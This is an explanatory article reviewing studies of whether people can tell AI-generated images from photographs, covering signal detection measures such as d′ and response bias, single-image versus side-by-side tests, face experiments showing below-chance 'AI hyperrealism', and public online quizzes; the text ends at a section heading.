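# Can people tell AI-generated images from photographs? The tests and what they measure

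## What the tests ask of people and how answers are scored

Since the late 2010s, psychologists and computer scientists have measured how well people can tell AI-generated images from photographs. They show volunteers a mixture of both, ask which is which, and count the correct answers. An AI-generated image here means a picture made wholly by a generative model, not an edited photograph. Published average scores range from about 50%, which is what guessing would give, to above 90%. Some of that spread reflects real differences between images and between viewers, but a good deal of it comes from how researchers asked the question and scored the answers.

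*Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which each trial takes a few seconds. A small cross appears in the middle of the screen for one second, followed by a portrait of a stranger. Participants look for as long as they like, then press a button marked REAL or AI. They practise on four portraits, learning each time whether they were right, and then judge ten photographs and ten AI-generated portraits without feedback. The portraits are at most 450 pixels across, and participants cannot zoom in. Of the 1,667 adults in the sample, 1,332 took the test on a phone.

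The models that make the AI-generated images in these tests, called generators, have changed over the years. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other, one that produces images and one that learns to distinguish them from real ones. StyleGAN2, the GAN used most often in these experiments, makes single faces. A diffusion model, such as Midjourney, Stable Diffusion or Adobe's Firefly, turns random noise into a picture step by step, usually guided by a text prompt. More recently, chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini have included image models, so users can ask for a picture during a conversation.

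### One image or two

The trial above is a single-image test, in which the viewer sees one picture and judges whether it is real or AI-generated. This is like looking at a profile photo with nothing to compare it to. The main alternative is the side-by-side test, in which the viewer sees a photograph and an AI-generated image together and says which is which. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, liken this to a quiz, or to a platform that displays a verified picture next to a suspicious one.

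The two formats are easy to confuse because both offer two possible answers. Psychologists call the side-by-side format "two-alternative forced choice", and writers sometimes apply that name to any test with two buttons, a mistake Mark Georgeson warns against in *Sensitivity and Bias*, a set of course notes for research students. The formats differ in how many images the viewer sees at once. A viewer who sees one image has to decide how suspicious it must look before she calls it artificial, and people set that threshold differently. Comparing two images only requires deciding which looks more artificial, so a general tendency to suspect everything or nothing cancels out. Kim and colleagues take care to classify their own test as the single-image kind because the two formats are scored with different formulas.

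### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Scoring a single-image test starts with two rates. The hit rate is the share of AI-generated images that people call AI-generated, and the false alarm rate is the share of real photographs that they call AI-generated. Accuracy, the figure quoted in headlines, is the share of all judgments that are correct. When a test contains equal numbers of photographs and AI-generated images, accuracy is one half plus half the difference between the hit rate and the false alarm rate.

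Accuracy depends on both how well a viewer separates the two kinds of image and which answer she favours when unsure. Signal detection theory, which psychologists first applied to perception, measures the two separately. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example from radiology. In 1949 the president of a radiologists' society pointed out that different radiologists sometimes read the same X-ray differently. They disagreed partly because some were readier than others to interpret a shadow as disease.

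Signal detection theory assumes that every image looks artificial to the viewer to some degree, and that she answers "AI" whenever that impression passes her personal threshold. AI-generated images look more artificial on average, but the two ranges overlap because some photographs look odd and some generated images look ordinary. If the impressions from each kind of image follow a bell curve, and both curves have the same width, the viewer's sensitivity is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations, written d′ ("d-prime"). A d′ of zero means that she cannot tell the two kinds of image apart.

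Stanislaw and Todorov illustrate this with peaks two standard deviations apart. A viewer with a fairly low threshold catches 93% of the signals but raises a false alarm on 31% of the rest. If she moves the threshold up to the midpoint between the peaks, her hit rate drops to 84% and her false alarm rate to 16%. Her d′ is 2 in both cases, because only the threshold has moved.

To get d′ from data, one converts each rate into a position on the bell curve. The function z does this: z of a proportion is the number of standard deviations above or below the mean at which that proportion of the curve lies to the left. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Then:

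d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The second quantity, c, measures response bias, meaning a tendency to answer "real" or "AI" more often whatever the image:

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

A c of zero means the viewer favours neither answer. When AI-generated images are the target to detect, a negative c means the viewer leans towards answering "AI", and a positive c means the viewer leans towards "real".

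*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) reports a large single-image test in which people judged 76% of AI images and 74% of photographs correctly. The hit rate is therefore 76%, and the false alarm rate, the share of photographs judged to be AI-generated, is 26%. The corresponding z values are 0.706 and −0.643, so d′ is 1.35. The bias c is −0.03, which is close to zero.

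Lu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing is not always believing*, gave fifty people 100 questions each without a time limit. Participants got 55.8% of the AI images and 66.9% of the photographs right, for an accuracy of 61.3%. The z of the hit rate is 0.146 and the z of the false alarm rate (33.1%) is −0.437, which gives a d′ of 0.58 and a c of +0.15, a modest lean towards "real". This lean may explain the better score on photographs, because people who say "real" more often than "AI" will get more of the photographs right for that reason alone. Lu and colleagues instead take the score as a sign that people have a superior ability to identify real photos after a lifetime of looking at them.

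Averages like these don't show how individuals differ. Calculating d′ for each person and then taking the mean gives a slightly different result. For adults in their twenties, Kim and colleagues get 2.33 this way and 2.41 by pooling everyone's answers.

Another difficulty with short tests is that someone who spots all ten AI images has a hit rate of 100%, and z(100%) is infinite. Stanislaw and Todorov describe several corrections. Kim and colleagues use one that adds 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of trials of each kind. With this correction, the highest possible d′ in a session with ten images of each kind is 3.38.

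### Why there is no chance level for a hit rate

A viewer who answers "AI" every time, without looking, has a hit rate of 100% because she labels every AI-generated image correctly. Her false alarm rate is also 100%, so the two z values are equal and her d′ is zero. A viewer who always answers "real" has a hit rate of zero, and one who tosses a coin has a hit rate of about 50%, but neither can tell the images apart any better than she can. A report that people identified, say, 60% of the AI-generated images therefore can't be interpreted without knowing how many photographs they also labeled as AI.

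Real observers can come close to answering "AI" every time. Kim and colleagues gave AI systems the same portrait test as their human participants, and Claude Opus 4.8 recognised 96.2% of the generated faces, compared with a human average of 84.7%. But it answered "AI" for 86.9% of all the portraits, including 68% of the photographs. On an even mix of generated faces and photographs, its accuracy was 64%, against about 85% for people.

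Accuracy can mislead too, though less badly. Georgeson imagines a team of doctors and a machine that both score 80% when looking for tumours in X-rays. The doctors make the two kinds of error equally often, while the machine misses almost no tumours but raises many false alarms. The machine extracts more information from the X-rays, with a d′ of 2.36 against the doctors' 1.68, but its bias towards reporting tumours lowers its accuracy to theirs. Claude Opus 4.8 also lost accuracy to bias. Its d′ was about 1.3, and an unbiased viewer with that sensitivity would have scored about 74%, ten points more than it did.

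A chance level of 50% for accuracy also depends on the mix of images. Velásquez-Salamanca, Martín-Pascual and Andreu-Sánchez (2025), in *Interpretation of AI-Generated vs. Human-Made Images*, showed 161 people 24 AI-generated pictures and 8 made by humans. Participants correctly identified 61% of the AI images and 78% of the human-made ones, so 65% of all their answers were right. Someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored 75% without any ability to tell the images apart, whereas the participants plainly had some, with a d′ of about 1.06. Because d′ is calculated from the two rates separately, its formula does not include the prevalence of AI images (their share of everything shown), though prevalence may well influence where people set their threshold.

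Researchers who train people to spot AI images have a particular reason to report both d′, which measures how well people tell AI images from real ones, and c, which measures their bias toward one answer. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes a training session built from 50 AI-generated images and only 7 real ones. This training might only have made people readier to say "AI", which would raise their hit rate without improving their ability to tell the images apart. The paper therefore calculates d′ and c separately, before and after training, to distinguish improved ability from a greater readiness to say "AI".

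### Converting between formats

People score higher side by side than on single images, and they should, even if their eyesight and knowledge stay the same. The reason is geometrical. In a single-image test, an unbiased viewer's threshold sits halfway between the two peaks, at a distance of d′/2 from each, and her accuracy is the share of the bell curve on the right side of that line. In a pair, she compares two impressions. The gap between them averages the full d′, but since both impressions vary, the gap varies more than either one does, by a factor of √2. The relevant distance is then d′/√2, which is larger than d′/2. Turned around, this gives two formulas:

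single image, no bias: d′ = 2 · z(accuracy)

side by side: d′ = √2 · z(accuracy)

A side-by-side score of 62% corresponds to a d′ of 0.43, which gives 58.5% in an unbiased single-image test. As d′ rises, the gap between the two scores widens, then narrows as both approach 100%.

| d′ | Accuracy, single image (no bias) | Accuracy, side by side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 64% |
| 1.0 | 69% | 76% |
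| 1.5 | 77% | 86% |
| 2.0 | 84% | 92% |
| 2.5 | 89% | 96% |

Guo and colleagues ran both formats on the same people, so their results can be used to check the formulas. Before any training, two groups looking at StyleGAN2 faces both scored 62.0% on side-by-side pairs. On single images they scored 56.5% and 58.0%, close to the 58.5% that the formulas predict. The experiment had ten such groups, two for each of five generators, and in all ten the predicted single-image score was within three and a half points of the actual one, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. That is a good fit for averages based on ten questions per person per format. People who score 76% on pairs in one study may therefore be no better at telling the images apart than people who score 69% on single images in another.

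### Ratings of realism

Some studies ask people how real an image looks rather than whether it is AI-generated. In *RAISE* (2025), 47 people saw one image at a time and rated its realness from 0 to 100, with labels from "Bad" to "Excellent". *Global-Local Image Perceptual Score (GLIPS)* (2024) describes a survey of 350 people who agreed or disagreed with statements such as "I can easily imagine seeing this image in the real world".

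Realism ratings can help someone improve a generator, but they do not show whether viewers can tell its output from photographs. A genuine photograph of a strange event, or one with garish lighting, may deserve a low rating, and a viewer can find a picture highly realistic while being quite sure that a machine made it. Photographs averaged 4.06 out of 5 in the GLIPS survey, short of full marks. In *Visual Verity in AI-Generated Imagery* (2024), viewers strongly agreed that a camera image looked like a photograph of a real scene in only 49% of responses. Another problem, which led Kamali and colleagues to avoid questions of this type, is that participants may guess what the researcher hopes to hear and answer accordingly.

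Velásquez-Salamanca and colleagues asked the same viewers to rate the realism of a set of pictures and to judge whether the same pictures were AI-generated or human-made, so the two measures can be compared directly. The realism ratings averaged 3.58 out of 5 for AI images and 4.22 for human-made ones, a difference of about 0.56 standard deviations. The judgments of origin gave a d′ of 1.06. On this rough comparison, the realism ratings separated the two kinds of image only about half as well as the judgments of origin did.

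Ratings of AI images varied more than ratings of human-made ones, with standard deviations of 1.33 and 0.95 respectively. The formula for d′ assumes equal spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov single out that assumption as suspect. Testing it requires graded answers rather than yes-or-no ones. It could plausibly fail here because an AI-generated image may contain an artifact, a visible flaw such as a malformed hand, that shows at a glance that it is AI-generated, while a photograph rarely contains anything that proves it genuine. If the spreads do differ, d′ shifts somewhat with the viewer's threshold. Comparisons between groups with similar bias should still hold, but a small difference in d′ between a very suspicious group and a very trusting one deserves less confidence.

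### Averages over people and averages over images

An average score of 50% can arise in at least two ways. People may be guessing on every image, or half of the images may be ones that 90% of viewers get right and the other half ones that 90% get wrong. In the second case, viewers respond consistently to something in the pictures, but it misleads them half the time. Distinguishing the two cases requires results for each image.

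The breakdown shows a wide range. In the experiment by Kamali and colleagues, the share of correct answers ran from 32% to 99% across individual AI images and from 28% to 92% across individual photographs. So behind the averages of 76% and 74% stood generated pictures that two viewers in three took for real, and at least one authentic photograph that nearly three in four called a fake. (The team left out images that more than 90% of people got right before it calculated the averages.)

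Scoring each person separately can show whether some people are better at the task than others. Among the 15,205 participants in that experiment who judged at least ten images, 34% got nine or more of the first ten right. About 1% would have done so by guessing, and about 24% if everyone had had the same 75% chance of being right on every image. Some viewers therefore do seem to be better than others, although people who enjoy succeeding may also be more likely to stay for ten images. In the much smaller test by Lu and colleagues, individual scores ranged from 40% to 73%.

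Images vary widely, so a study's images are a sample, just as its participants are, and its result should hold for other images of the same kind. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, complain that psychologists seldom take the sampling of their materials into account, despite numerous warnings. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* argues that a study with few stimuli typically cannot reach full statistical power, however many participants it recruits. It describes research on the "risky shift", the supposed tendency of groups to make bolder decisions than individuals. Almost all of that research used a single set of test problems, which later proved highly unrepresentative.

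The main phase of Kamali and colleagues' experiment collected 539,749 responses. If each response counted as independent evidence, the average for photographs would have a margin of error well under half a percentage point. Calculated over the 149 photographs instead, the 95% interval is 72% to 76%. Most experiments use far fewer images. Guo and colleagues used thirty generated faces per generator, divided between the tests before and after training. That is enough to compare two formats on the same material, but it is weak support for a general claim about what StyleGAN2 can do.

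### HYPE and the first standard tests

The tests began as a way to grade image generators. People who built GANs in the 2010s needed to know whether a new model was better than the last. They relied on automatic scores of doubtful value or on informal surveys of online workers, and small changes in the task could swing the survey results. In *HYPE* (Human eYe Perceptual Evaluation), Zhou, Gordon and colleagues (2019) proposed a standard procedure borrowed from the psychology of perception.

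HYPE came in two versions. The timed one measured how long a person has to see an image to tell whether it is real. Each image appeared briefly, followed by four patterns of visual noise to erase any afterimage. The viewer then answered and learned whether she was right. Exposures started at half a second, then got shorter after consistently correct answers and longer after errors, within limits of 100 and 1,000 milliseconds, until they settled near the shortest time at which she could still do the task. Viewers could spot images from two older GANs even at the 100-millisecond minimum. They needed 363 milliseconds for large, detailed faces from StyleGAN, the strongest generator of the day.

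The untimed version took ten minutes per person instead of an hour and cost about $60 per generator instead of $360. Each viewer judged 50 real and 50 generated images, and the score was the percentage they got wrong. A score of 50% meant that people could not tell the generated images from the real ones, and a higher score meant that the generated images looked more real than the real ones. Zhou and colleagues told viewers about the even split in advance because online workers share information and would have found out anyway, some sooner than others.

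StyleGAN scored 27.6% on detailed faces 1,024 pixels square, which corresponds to a d′ of about 1.2 with hardly any bias. It scored 50.7% on celebrity faces shrunk to 64 pixels square. Viewers called 62.2% of those fakes real and 39.3% of the real images fake, so d′ was practically zero and the answers leaned towards "real". At that size the photographs had lost most of what makes them convincing, and Zhou and colleagues note that a score above 50% is relative to the real images in the comparison.

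Their viewers also had to pass an entrance test, getting at least 65% right on both the real and the fake images, and then earned two cents for every right answer. This is sensible for grading a generator, which takes attentive judges who will notice small improvements, but it makes the error rates a poor estimate of how often ordinary people are fooled.

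## Laboratory experiments with faces

Faces were the first subject that generators could make well enough to fool people. *More Real than Real* (2021), an early experiment, showed viewers the output of three GANs, from 2017, 2018 and 2019 (StyleGAN2). Until a few years earlier, people could make realistic artificial portraits only by editing them by hand.

StyleGAN2's developers had trained it on Flickr-Faces-HQ, a public collection of portraits from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so researchers could test people on generated faces alongside the kind of photographs the generator had learned to imitate. The two best-known experiments of this type appeared in 2022 and 2023. They are now out of date as a guide to what generators can do, but later work has confirmed their finding that people can do worse than chance at this task.

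### Nightingale and Farid's three experiments

Sophie Nightingale of Lancaster University and Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, published *AI-Synthesized Faces are Indistinguishable from Real Faces and More Trustworthy* in 2022. They started with 400 StyleGAN2 faces, half male and half female, divided equally among Black, East Asian, South Asian and White faces. To find a real counterpart for each one, they used a neural network to reduce every face to a short list of numbers describing its appearance and pick out the Flickr photographs with the most similar numbers. From these they chose a match by hand, avoiding photographs with a busy background or other people in the frame. Farid explains in *How realistic are AI-generated faces?* that the faces in each pair resembled each other in gender, age, race and overall appearance.

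The matching matters because viewers will use any difference they can find. If the people in the photographs had been older than those in the generated images, a viewer could have told the two apart by age, and her score would not have measured whether generated faces look artificial.

In the first experiment, 315 online workers saw a brief tutorial with examples of real and AI-generated faces. Each then judged 128 faces, half of them real, one at a time. They were right 48.2% of the time, close to chance.

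In a second experiment, another 219 people took a short lesson on the artifacts that StyleGAN2 tends to leave, then learned after each answer whether it was right. Their accuracy was 59.0%, equivalent to a d′ of about 0.46 if they favoured neither answer. Because everyone got both the lesson and the feedback, the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

In the third experiment, 223 people rated how trustworthy each face looked on a scale from 1 to 7, rather than judging whether it was real. Generated faces averaged 4.82 and real ones 4.48. The difference is reliable but modest, and smaller than the gap between women's faces (4.94) and men's (4.36) in the same ratings. Smiling does not explain the higher ratings for generated faces. According to Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces say researchers*, 65.5% of the real faces were smiling,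 against 58.8% of the generated ones. Nightingale and Farid suggest that generated faces look more like an average face, which people tend to trust. The ratings don't measure whether anyone would believe a message that came with the picture.

### How people score below chance

Accuracy differed greatly between groups of faces, which the 48.2% average doesn't show. Miller, Steward and colleagues (2023) separated Nightingale and Farid's data by the race of the faces in *AI Hyperrealism*. They found that participants had judged 69.5% of the White generated faces to be human, but only 52.2% of the White real ones. For the other faces, the two figures were nearly equal, at 50.5% and 51.3%. Participants were therefore right about 41% of the time on White faces and 50% of the time on the rest. White faces made up a quarter of the set, which brings the overall average to 48%.

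To score 41% over thousands of answers, viewers must be able to see some difference between the two kinds of face and be interpreting it the wrong way round. If they had reversed every answer, they would have scored 59%. Guessing would give a score close to 50%. So would a bias towards answering "real" alone, if the test contained equal numbers of each kind of image, because it would lose points on the generated faces but gain them on the photographs. In signal detection terms, the viewers' sensitivity (d′) was negative. Miller and colleagues calculated an average of −0.59 for White faces and call the effect "AI hyperrealism".

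They then repeated the test with 124 White Americans, each of whom judged 50 generated and 50 real White faces from the same collection. Participants judged 65.9% of the generated faces and 51.1% of the real ones to be human, for a d′ of −0.49. Four of the five faces most often judged human were generated, and four of the five most often judged artificial were real.

A later version of the generator, StyleGAN3, had the same effect. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested two groups of ordinary viewers without training, 123 people in all. The groups identified only 30% and 31% of the generated faces. They also called real faces artificial about 46% of the time, according to Live Science's *AI is getting better and better at generating faces*. The average d′ was −0.47 in one group and −0.49 in the other.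 Both groups also leaned towards answering "real", which lowered the share of generated faces they caught. A viewer with the same d′ and no bias would have caught about 40%.

Gray and colleagues also ran a side-by-side version with 119 new people, who chose correctly 42% of the time. Response bias cancels out in this format, so the generated face must have looked more real to them than the photograph.

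### What misled the viewers

Miller and colleagues looked for an explanation in face-space theory, which comes from research on how people recognise each other. In this theory, each face is a point in a space with many dimensions, such as the width of the nose or the distance between the eyes. The average face is at the centre, and most real faces cluster around it. Faces near the centre resemble many others, so they seem familiar but are soon forgotten. Unusual faces lie further out, where they have few neighbours and are easier to remember.

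A generator reproduces the most common features of its training photographs, so its faces should be closer to the average face than real ones are. Viewers might then take the resulting familiarity as a sign that the face is real.

To test this, the team asked 610 other people to rate the same 200 faces, without mentioning that some were artificial. Each person rated the faces on one of fourteen attributes, such as attractiveness, symmetry or familiarity. The researchers could then check whether each attribute differed between generated and real faces, and whether it had influenced the judgments in the earlier test. An attribute misleads people when it is more common in generated faces but makes them answer "human".

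Three attributes misled viewers. Generated faces looked better proportioned, more familiar and less memorable than real ones, and people associated all three qualities with real faces. Proportions accounted for about 70% of the combined effect. Viewers used some other cues correctly. For example, they were suspicious of very attractive or symmetrical faces, and the generated faces were more attractive and symmetrical than the real ones. But these cues were too weak to make up for the misleading ones.

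The generated faces looked more average, which would have been a useful clue, but averageness had almost no direct influence on people's answers. *Face Averageness as a Predictor of Perceived Realism and Trustworthiness* (Ivory and Nightingale, 2026) came to a similar result by measuring the faces instead of asking for opinions. Ivory and Nightingale used software to locate 478 points on each of 1,200 faces (400 real, 400 from StyleGAN2 and 400 from Adobe Firefly), then calculated how far each face was from the average real face of the same sex and race. Generated faces were slightly closer to the average, as the theory predicts. But people were no more or less accurate on the more average faces, whether the faces were real or came from StyleGAN2 or Firefly, and whatever their sex and race.

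This weakens the simplest version of the explanation, that a face fools people because it is average. Averageness could still matter indirectly, by making a face look well proportioned and familiar. The fourteen ratings overlap a good deal, so a statistical model that includes all of them cannot cleanly separate their effects. Ivory and Nightingale add that the average of a set of measurements may not be what people perceive as an average face.

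The ratings did contain enough information to do the task well. Miller and colleagues gave them to a machine-learning program, which classified 94% of the faces correctly. The program had an advantage over a person taking the test because it learned from faces labeled with the right answer and used ratings averaged over about twenty people.

### Why the effect appeared for White faces

About 69% of the photographs used to train StyleGAN2 showed White people. Miller and colleagues argue that the generator therefore learned the regularities of White faces best and made White faces the most convincingly.

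The evidence fits this account but doesn't prove it. The researchers who assembled the set had removed faces with obvious artifacts, which probably made the test harder than one using a random sample of the generator's output. But they applied the same standard to every race, so this screening can't explain why accuracy on White faces in particular was below chance. The viewers' own race doesn't seem to explain it either. White and non-White participants in Nightingale and Farid's experiment did not differ reliably in their accuracy on the White faces. Gray and colleagues found that viewers, whatever their ethnicity, tended to do better on non-White generated faces than on White ones. A direct test would compare StyleGAN2 with a version trained on equal numbers of faces from each group, as Miller and colleagues suggest.

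### Confidence

Miller and colleagues also asked participants how confident they were in each answer, from 0 to 100. People who mistook more of the generated faces for human tended to be more confident in their judgments of those faces (a correlation of 0.39). On real faces, by contrast, more confident people tended to make fewer errors. Overall, 59% of participants tended to be more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

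The paper compares this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people who are bad at something to overestimate how good they are. A simpler explanation may be that people are usually more confident when a face gives them a strong impression. If that impression is misleading, the faces that seem most obviously human will include many generated ones, and viewers will confidently misjudge them.

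Results from a different generator are consistent with this. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) tested 172 people aged 18 to 30 on 20 real faces and 20 made by Adobe Firefly, each shown for 2.75 seconds. Participants were right 65.5% of the time and more confident when they were right. Overconfidence may therefore depend as much on the faces in the test as on the people taking it.

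### Remembering generated faces

The experiments described so far asked people directly whether a face was real. In *Recognition of real and artificial intelligence-generated faces*, Sulimani, van Hunenstijn and Albonico (2026) tested whether people remember generated faces as well as real ones. The real faces came from the Chicago Face Database, a collection made for psychological research. The researchers used a commercial website, Generated Photos, to generate a counterpart to each real face with similar age, colouring and facial structure. All 64 faces were White and had neutral expressions. The researchers converted them to greyscale and cropped them to an oval without the hair or the outline of the head.

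The analysis included 54 participants. They first rated the attractiveness of 32 faces, without knowing that a memory test would follow. They then saw pairs of faces, one from the first stage and one new, and picked the one they had seen before. Finally, they looked at the original 32 faces again and judged whether each was human or AI-generated.

Participants recognised 72.9% of the generated faces and 66.6% of the real ones. On the face of it, this contradicts the finding of Miller and colleagues that generated faces are less memorable. But the result depends on what the two faces in a pair were:

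| Faces in the pair | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Both real | 74.8% |
| Both generated | 65.5% |
| One of each, generated face seen before | 79.8% |
| One of each, real face seen before | 58.2% |

Participants did better when both faces in a pair were real than when both were generated. The advantage for generated faces comes entirely from the mixed pairs, in which participants chose the generated face about 61% of the time, although it was the right answer only half the time. They seem to have preferred generated faces whether or not they had seen them before. Sulimani and colleagues similarly suggest that generated faces resemble one another, so a new one is easy to confuse with one seen earlier. This agrees well with the earlier finding that generated faces are familiar but hard to remember.

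The results of the last stage conflict with those of the earlier experiments. Participants correctly classified 64.9% of the generated faces and 64.7% of the real ones, with no bias towards either answer. The table compares these results with those for StyleGAN faces.

| Experiment | Generated faces called AI | Real faces called AI | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and Farid, White faces | 30.5% | 47.8% | −0.59 |
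| Nightingale and Farid, other faces | 49.5% | 48.7% | 0.02 |
| Miller and colleagues, White faces | 34.1% | 48.9% | −0.49 |
| Gray and colleagues, untrained viewers | 30–31% | about 46% | −0.47 to −0.49 |
| Sulimani and colleagues, White faces | 64.9% | 35.3% | 0.76 |

(The values 0.02 and 0.76 are calculated from group averages, the others from individual scores.)

People told generated faces from real ones better than chance in Nightingale and Farid's second experiment, with 59%, and in 2019 Zhou and colleagues recorded roughly 72% for an earlier StyleGAN. Sulimani and colleagues nevertheless describe their experiment as the first to find better-than-chance performance. Their figure of 65% is still high for greyscale faces without hair, and the paper gives two plausible reasons: the faces came from a different source, which may have left cues that StyleGAN2 does not, and participants had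 already seen each face twice. Two thirds of participants said they had relied on skin texture. Another possible reason is that the real and generated images differed in lighting or processing, since they came from unrelated collections. The earlier experiments largely avoided this problem by taking their photographs from the data used to develop the generator.

### Portraits without a scene

Matched faces, equal numbers of each kind and a hundred or so trials per person allow researchers to measure sensitivity cleanly and to trace errors to particular features. But the pictures are all nearly the same. StyleGAN faces look straight ahead, from the neck up, against a plain background. Farid points out that the generator even places the eyes at the same height and the same distance apart in every image. People tend to look at the eyes and mouth and to overlook impossible shapes behind the head,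 but researchers had usually removed images with such flaws from these experiments. The pictures also contain no hands, crowds or written signs for the generator to get wrong, and no event that might seem implausible. The results apply best to images like a stranger's profile picture on social media, and much less to a supposed news photograph.

Results also depend on the generator. *AI-Generated Faces are Becoming More Trustworthy*, by Alexis McGuire, Nightingale, Farid and others, compared real faces with ones from StyleGAN2 and Firefly. Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers* reports that participants were right 58.4% of the time overall and found the Firefly faces less realistic than the older StyleGAN2 ones. Yet a separate group rated the Firefly faces the most trustworthy, at 4.70 out of 7, compared with 4.36 for StyleGAN2 and 4.03 for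 real people.

Later results are mixed. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT could make convincing pictures even of people the viewers knew. But the adults in the portrait test by Kim and colleagues were right about 85% of the time.

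## Public online quizzes

The face experiments showed recruited participants a narrow range of portraits, whereas a public quiz can include pictures of anything and is open to anyone with the link. For each game, the site draws perhaps fifteen or twenty images at random from a pool of photographs and AI-generated images. It shows them one at a time and records the player's answers. Players can start again with a new random draw or quit halfway through. This produces many single-image judgments, but the researchers have little control over who plays or how long they stay.

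### Microsoft's "Real or Not"

In 2024 Microsoft released a quiz called "Real or Not" as part of a campaign against deceptive AI in that year's elections. The company's president advertised it on LinkedIn with a picture of a handsome dog, as GeekWire reported. Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025), in *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, analysed the games that people finished between 1 and 8 August 2024. About 12,500 players around the world completed 17,340 games of 15 images and made roughly 287,000 judgments. (Those games should yield only 260,100 judgments, and Roca and colleagues do not explain the difference.)

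The pool held about 350 copyright-free photographs and about 700 images from diffusion models: DALL-E 3, Midjourney v6, two versions of Stable Diffusion and Amazon's Titan. The team also added faces made by GANs. Some of the Stable Diffusion images were inpaintings, which are photographs with one part replaced. Software selected a random object or area, another model described it, and Stable Diffusion generated a replacement from the description. The quiz counted inpaintings as AI-generated, although most of their pixels came from a camera.

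Players judged 62% of the images correctly. They were right on 63% of the AI images, and the published totals imply about 60% on the photographs. That gives a d′ of about 0.6, much the same as in the test of fifty people by Lu and colleagues. Roca and colleagues call the overall score just slightly better than flipping a coin, but a coin is the wrong comparison, as it was for the test by Velásquez-Salamanca and colleagues. About two thirds of the judgments in this quiz concerned AI images, so someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored more than 67%.

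PetaPixel's *A Little Over 50% of People Can Recognize AI Images* (2025) presents this share of judgments as a share of people in its headline. Nearly everyone may be right somewhat more often than wrong, so an average of 62% doesn't mean that only 62% of people can do the task.

Roca and colleagues tried to include both easy images, with obvious artifacts, and challenging ones, in proportions that varied by generator. They did not seek out the most deceptive images or sample each generator's output at random. The average therefore depends partly on how many easy images they included, and they warn readers not to use the results to rank the generators.

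Players missed GAN faces and inpaintings more than half the time. PetaPixel gives an error rate of 55% for the GAN faces, although GANs were the oldest technology in the pool. Roca and colleagues point out that these faces look like amateur snapshots because developers trained the GANs on similar pictures. Midjourney and DALL-E 3 tend to produce a polished studio look, which the public may have learned to recognise.

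This is also why Roca and colleagues think their result overstates what people can do today. Newer generators such as Flux can imitate amateur photography when prompted. The paper includes some persuasive examples, but the quiz didn't include any, so its data can't test the prediction. Newer generators don't always lower people's scores. In the portrait test by Kim and colleagues, people were right about 80% of the time on images from ChatGPT-4o and 89% on those from Google's Imagen 3.

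### People and landscapes

Players of Microsoft's quiz were right about 65% of pictures of people and 59% of natural and urban landscapes. Roca and colleagues suggest that this is because humans are so good at recognising faces that they notice when something is wrong with one. They cite the test by Lu and colleagues, which found the same pattern.

The results for GAN faces don't fit this explanation well, because those pictures show little except a face and players got most of them wrong. Another explanation is that a generator has more to get wrong when it draws a whole person. An extra finger on a hand is an obvious mistake, while an extra branch on a tree is not. This would make people harder to draw convincingly for diffusion models, but not for a GAN that makes only faces.

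The choice of pictures may also explain part of the difference. Nobody matched the images of people and landscapes for quality, and the score for people would be higher if a larger share of those images had obvious flaws. The gap is six percentage points, which is small enough for this to matter.

### Pavão's deliberately hard quiz

*We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) describes a much smaller quiz that was designed to be difficult. The photographs came from CC12M, a large collection of captioned web images published in 2021. Pavão chose random entries whose captions began with "a man" or "a woman", then removed obvious celebrities and filtered the rest for quality. Pavão used each photograph's caption as a prompt for Midjourney v7, so that the photographs and generated images would show similar scenes, poses and clothes. Each prompt was run several times and only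 the most realistic results were kept, since many of the others looked artificial. The final pool contained 120 images.

In total, 165 people played 233 games of 20 images each. They correctly identified 55.8% of photographs and 51.8% of Midjourney images, and were right 53.8% of the time overall. These rates give a d′ of only 0.19.

The title still claims more than the quiz can support. Nobody knows how players would have done on the pictures Pavão threw away. Pavão defends the selection by arguing that people who post AI portraits online also choose their best attempts. That is a fair reason to study such images, but it limits the conclusion to well-chosen Midjourney pictures of strangers. The adults Kim and colleagues tested were right about 85% of the time, so they could identify many AI-generated portraits.

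Even on this set of images, the players as a group did slightly better than guessing, with an average nearly four standard errors above 50%, so "not able" is too strong. Success rates on individual images ranged from 26% to 87%. Each image appeared in about 39 games. If every player had guessed at random, the highest success rate among the 120 images would have been around 70%, so players must have recognised something in the image that reached 87%.

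The players also seem to have differed in skill. If they had all had the same 54% chance of being right on every image, luck alone would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The actual figure was 14, and differences in skill with a standard deviation of eight or nine points could explain the excess. The players came mainly through personal networks, social media and professional contacts. Pavão suspects that they knew more about AI than most people, and that the general public would do worse.

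Answers took 7.3 seconds on average. Quick answers were close to random, and slow ones were more often correct. Pavão concludes from this that beating chance requires careful inspection. But players set their own pace, so those who took longer may already have been more skilled or more motivated. Only an experiment that assigns viewing times at random can separate these explanations.

Players scored little better when they played again. First games averaged 53.3%, which implies about 55% for later games, but there were so few later games that the difference could easily be due to chance.

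### Why 54%, 62% and 71% are not a trend

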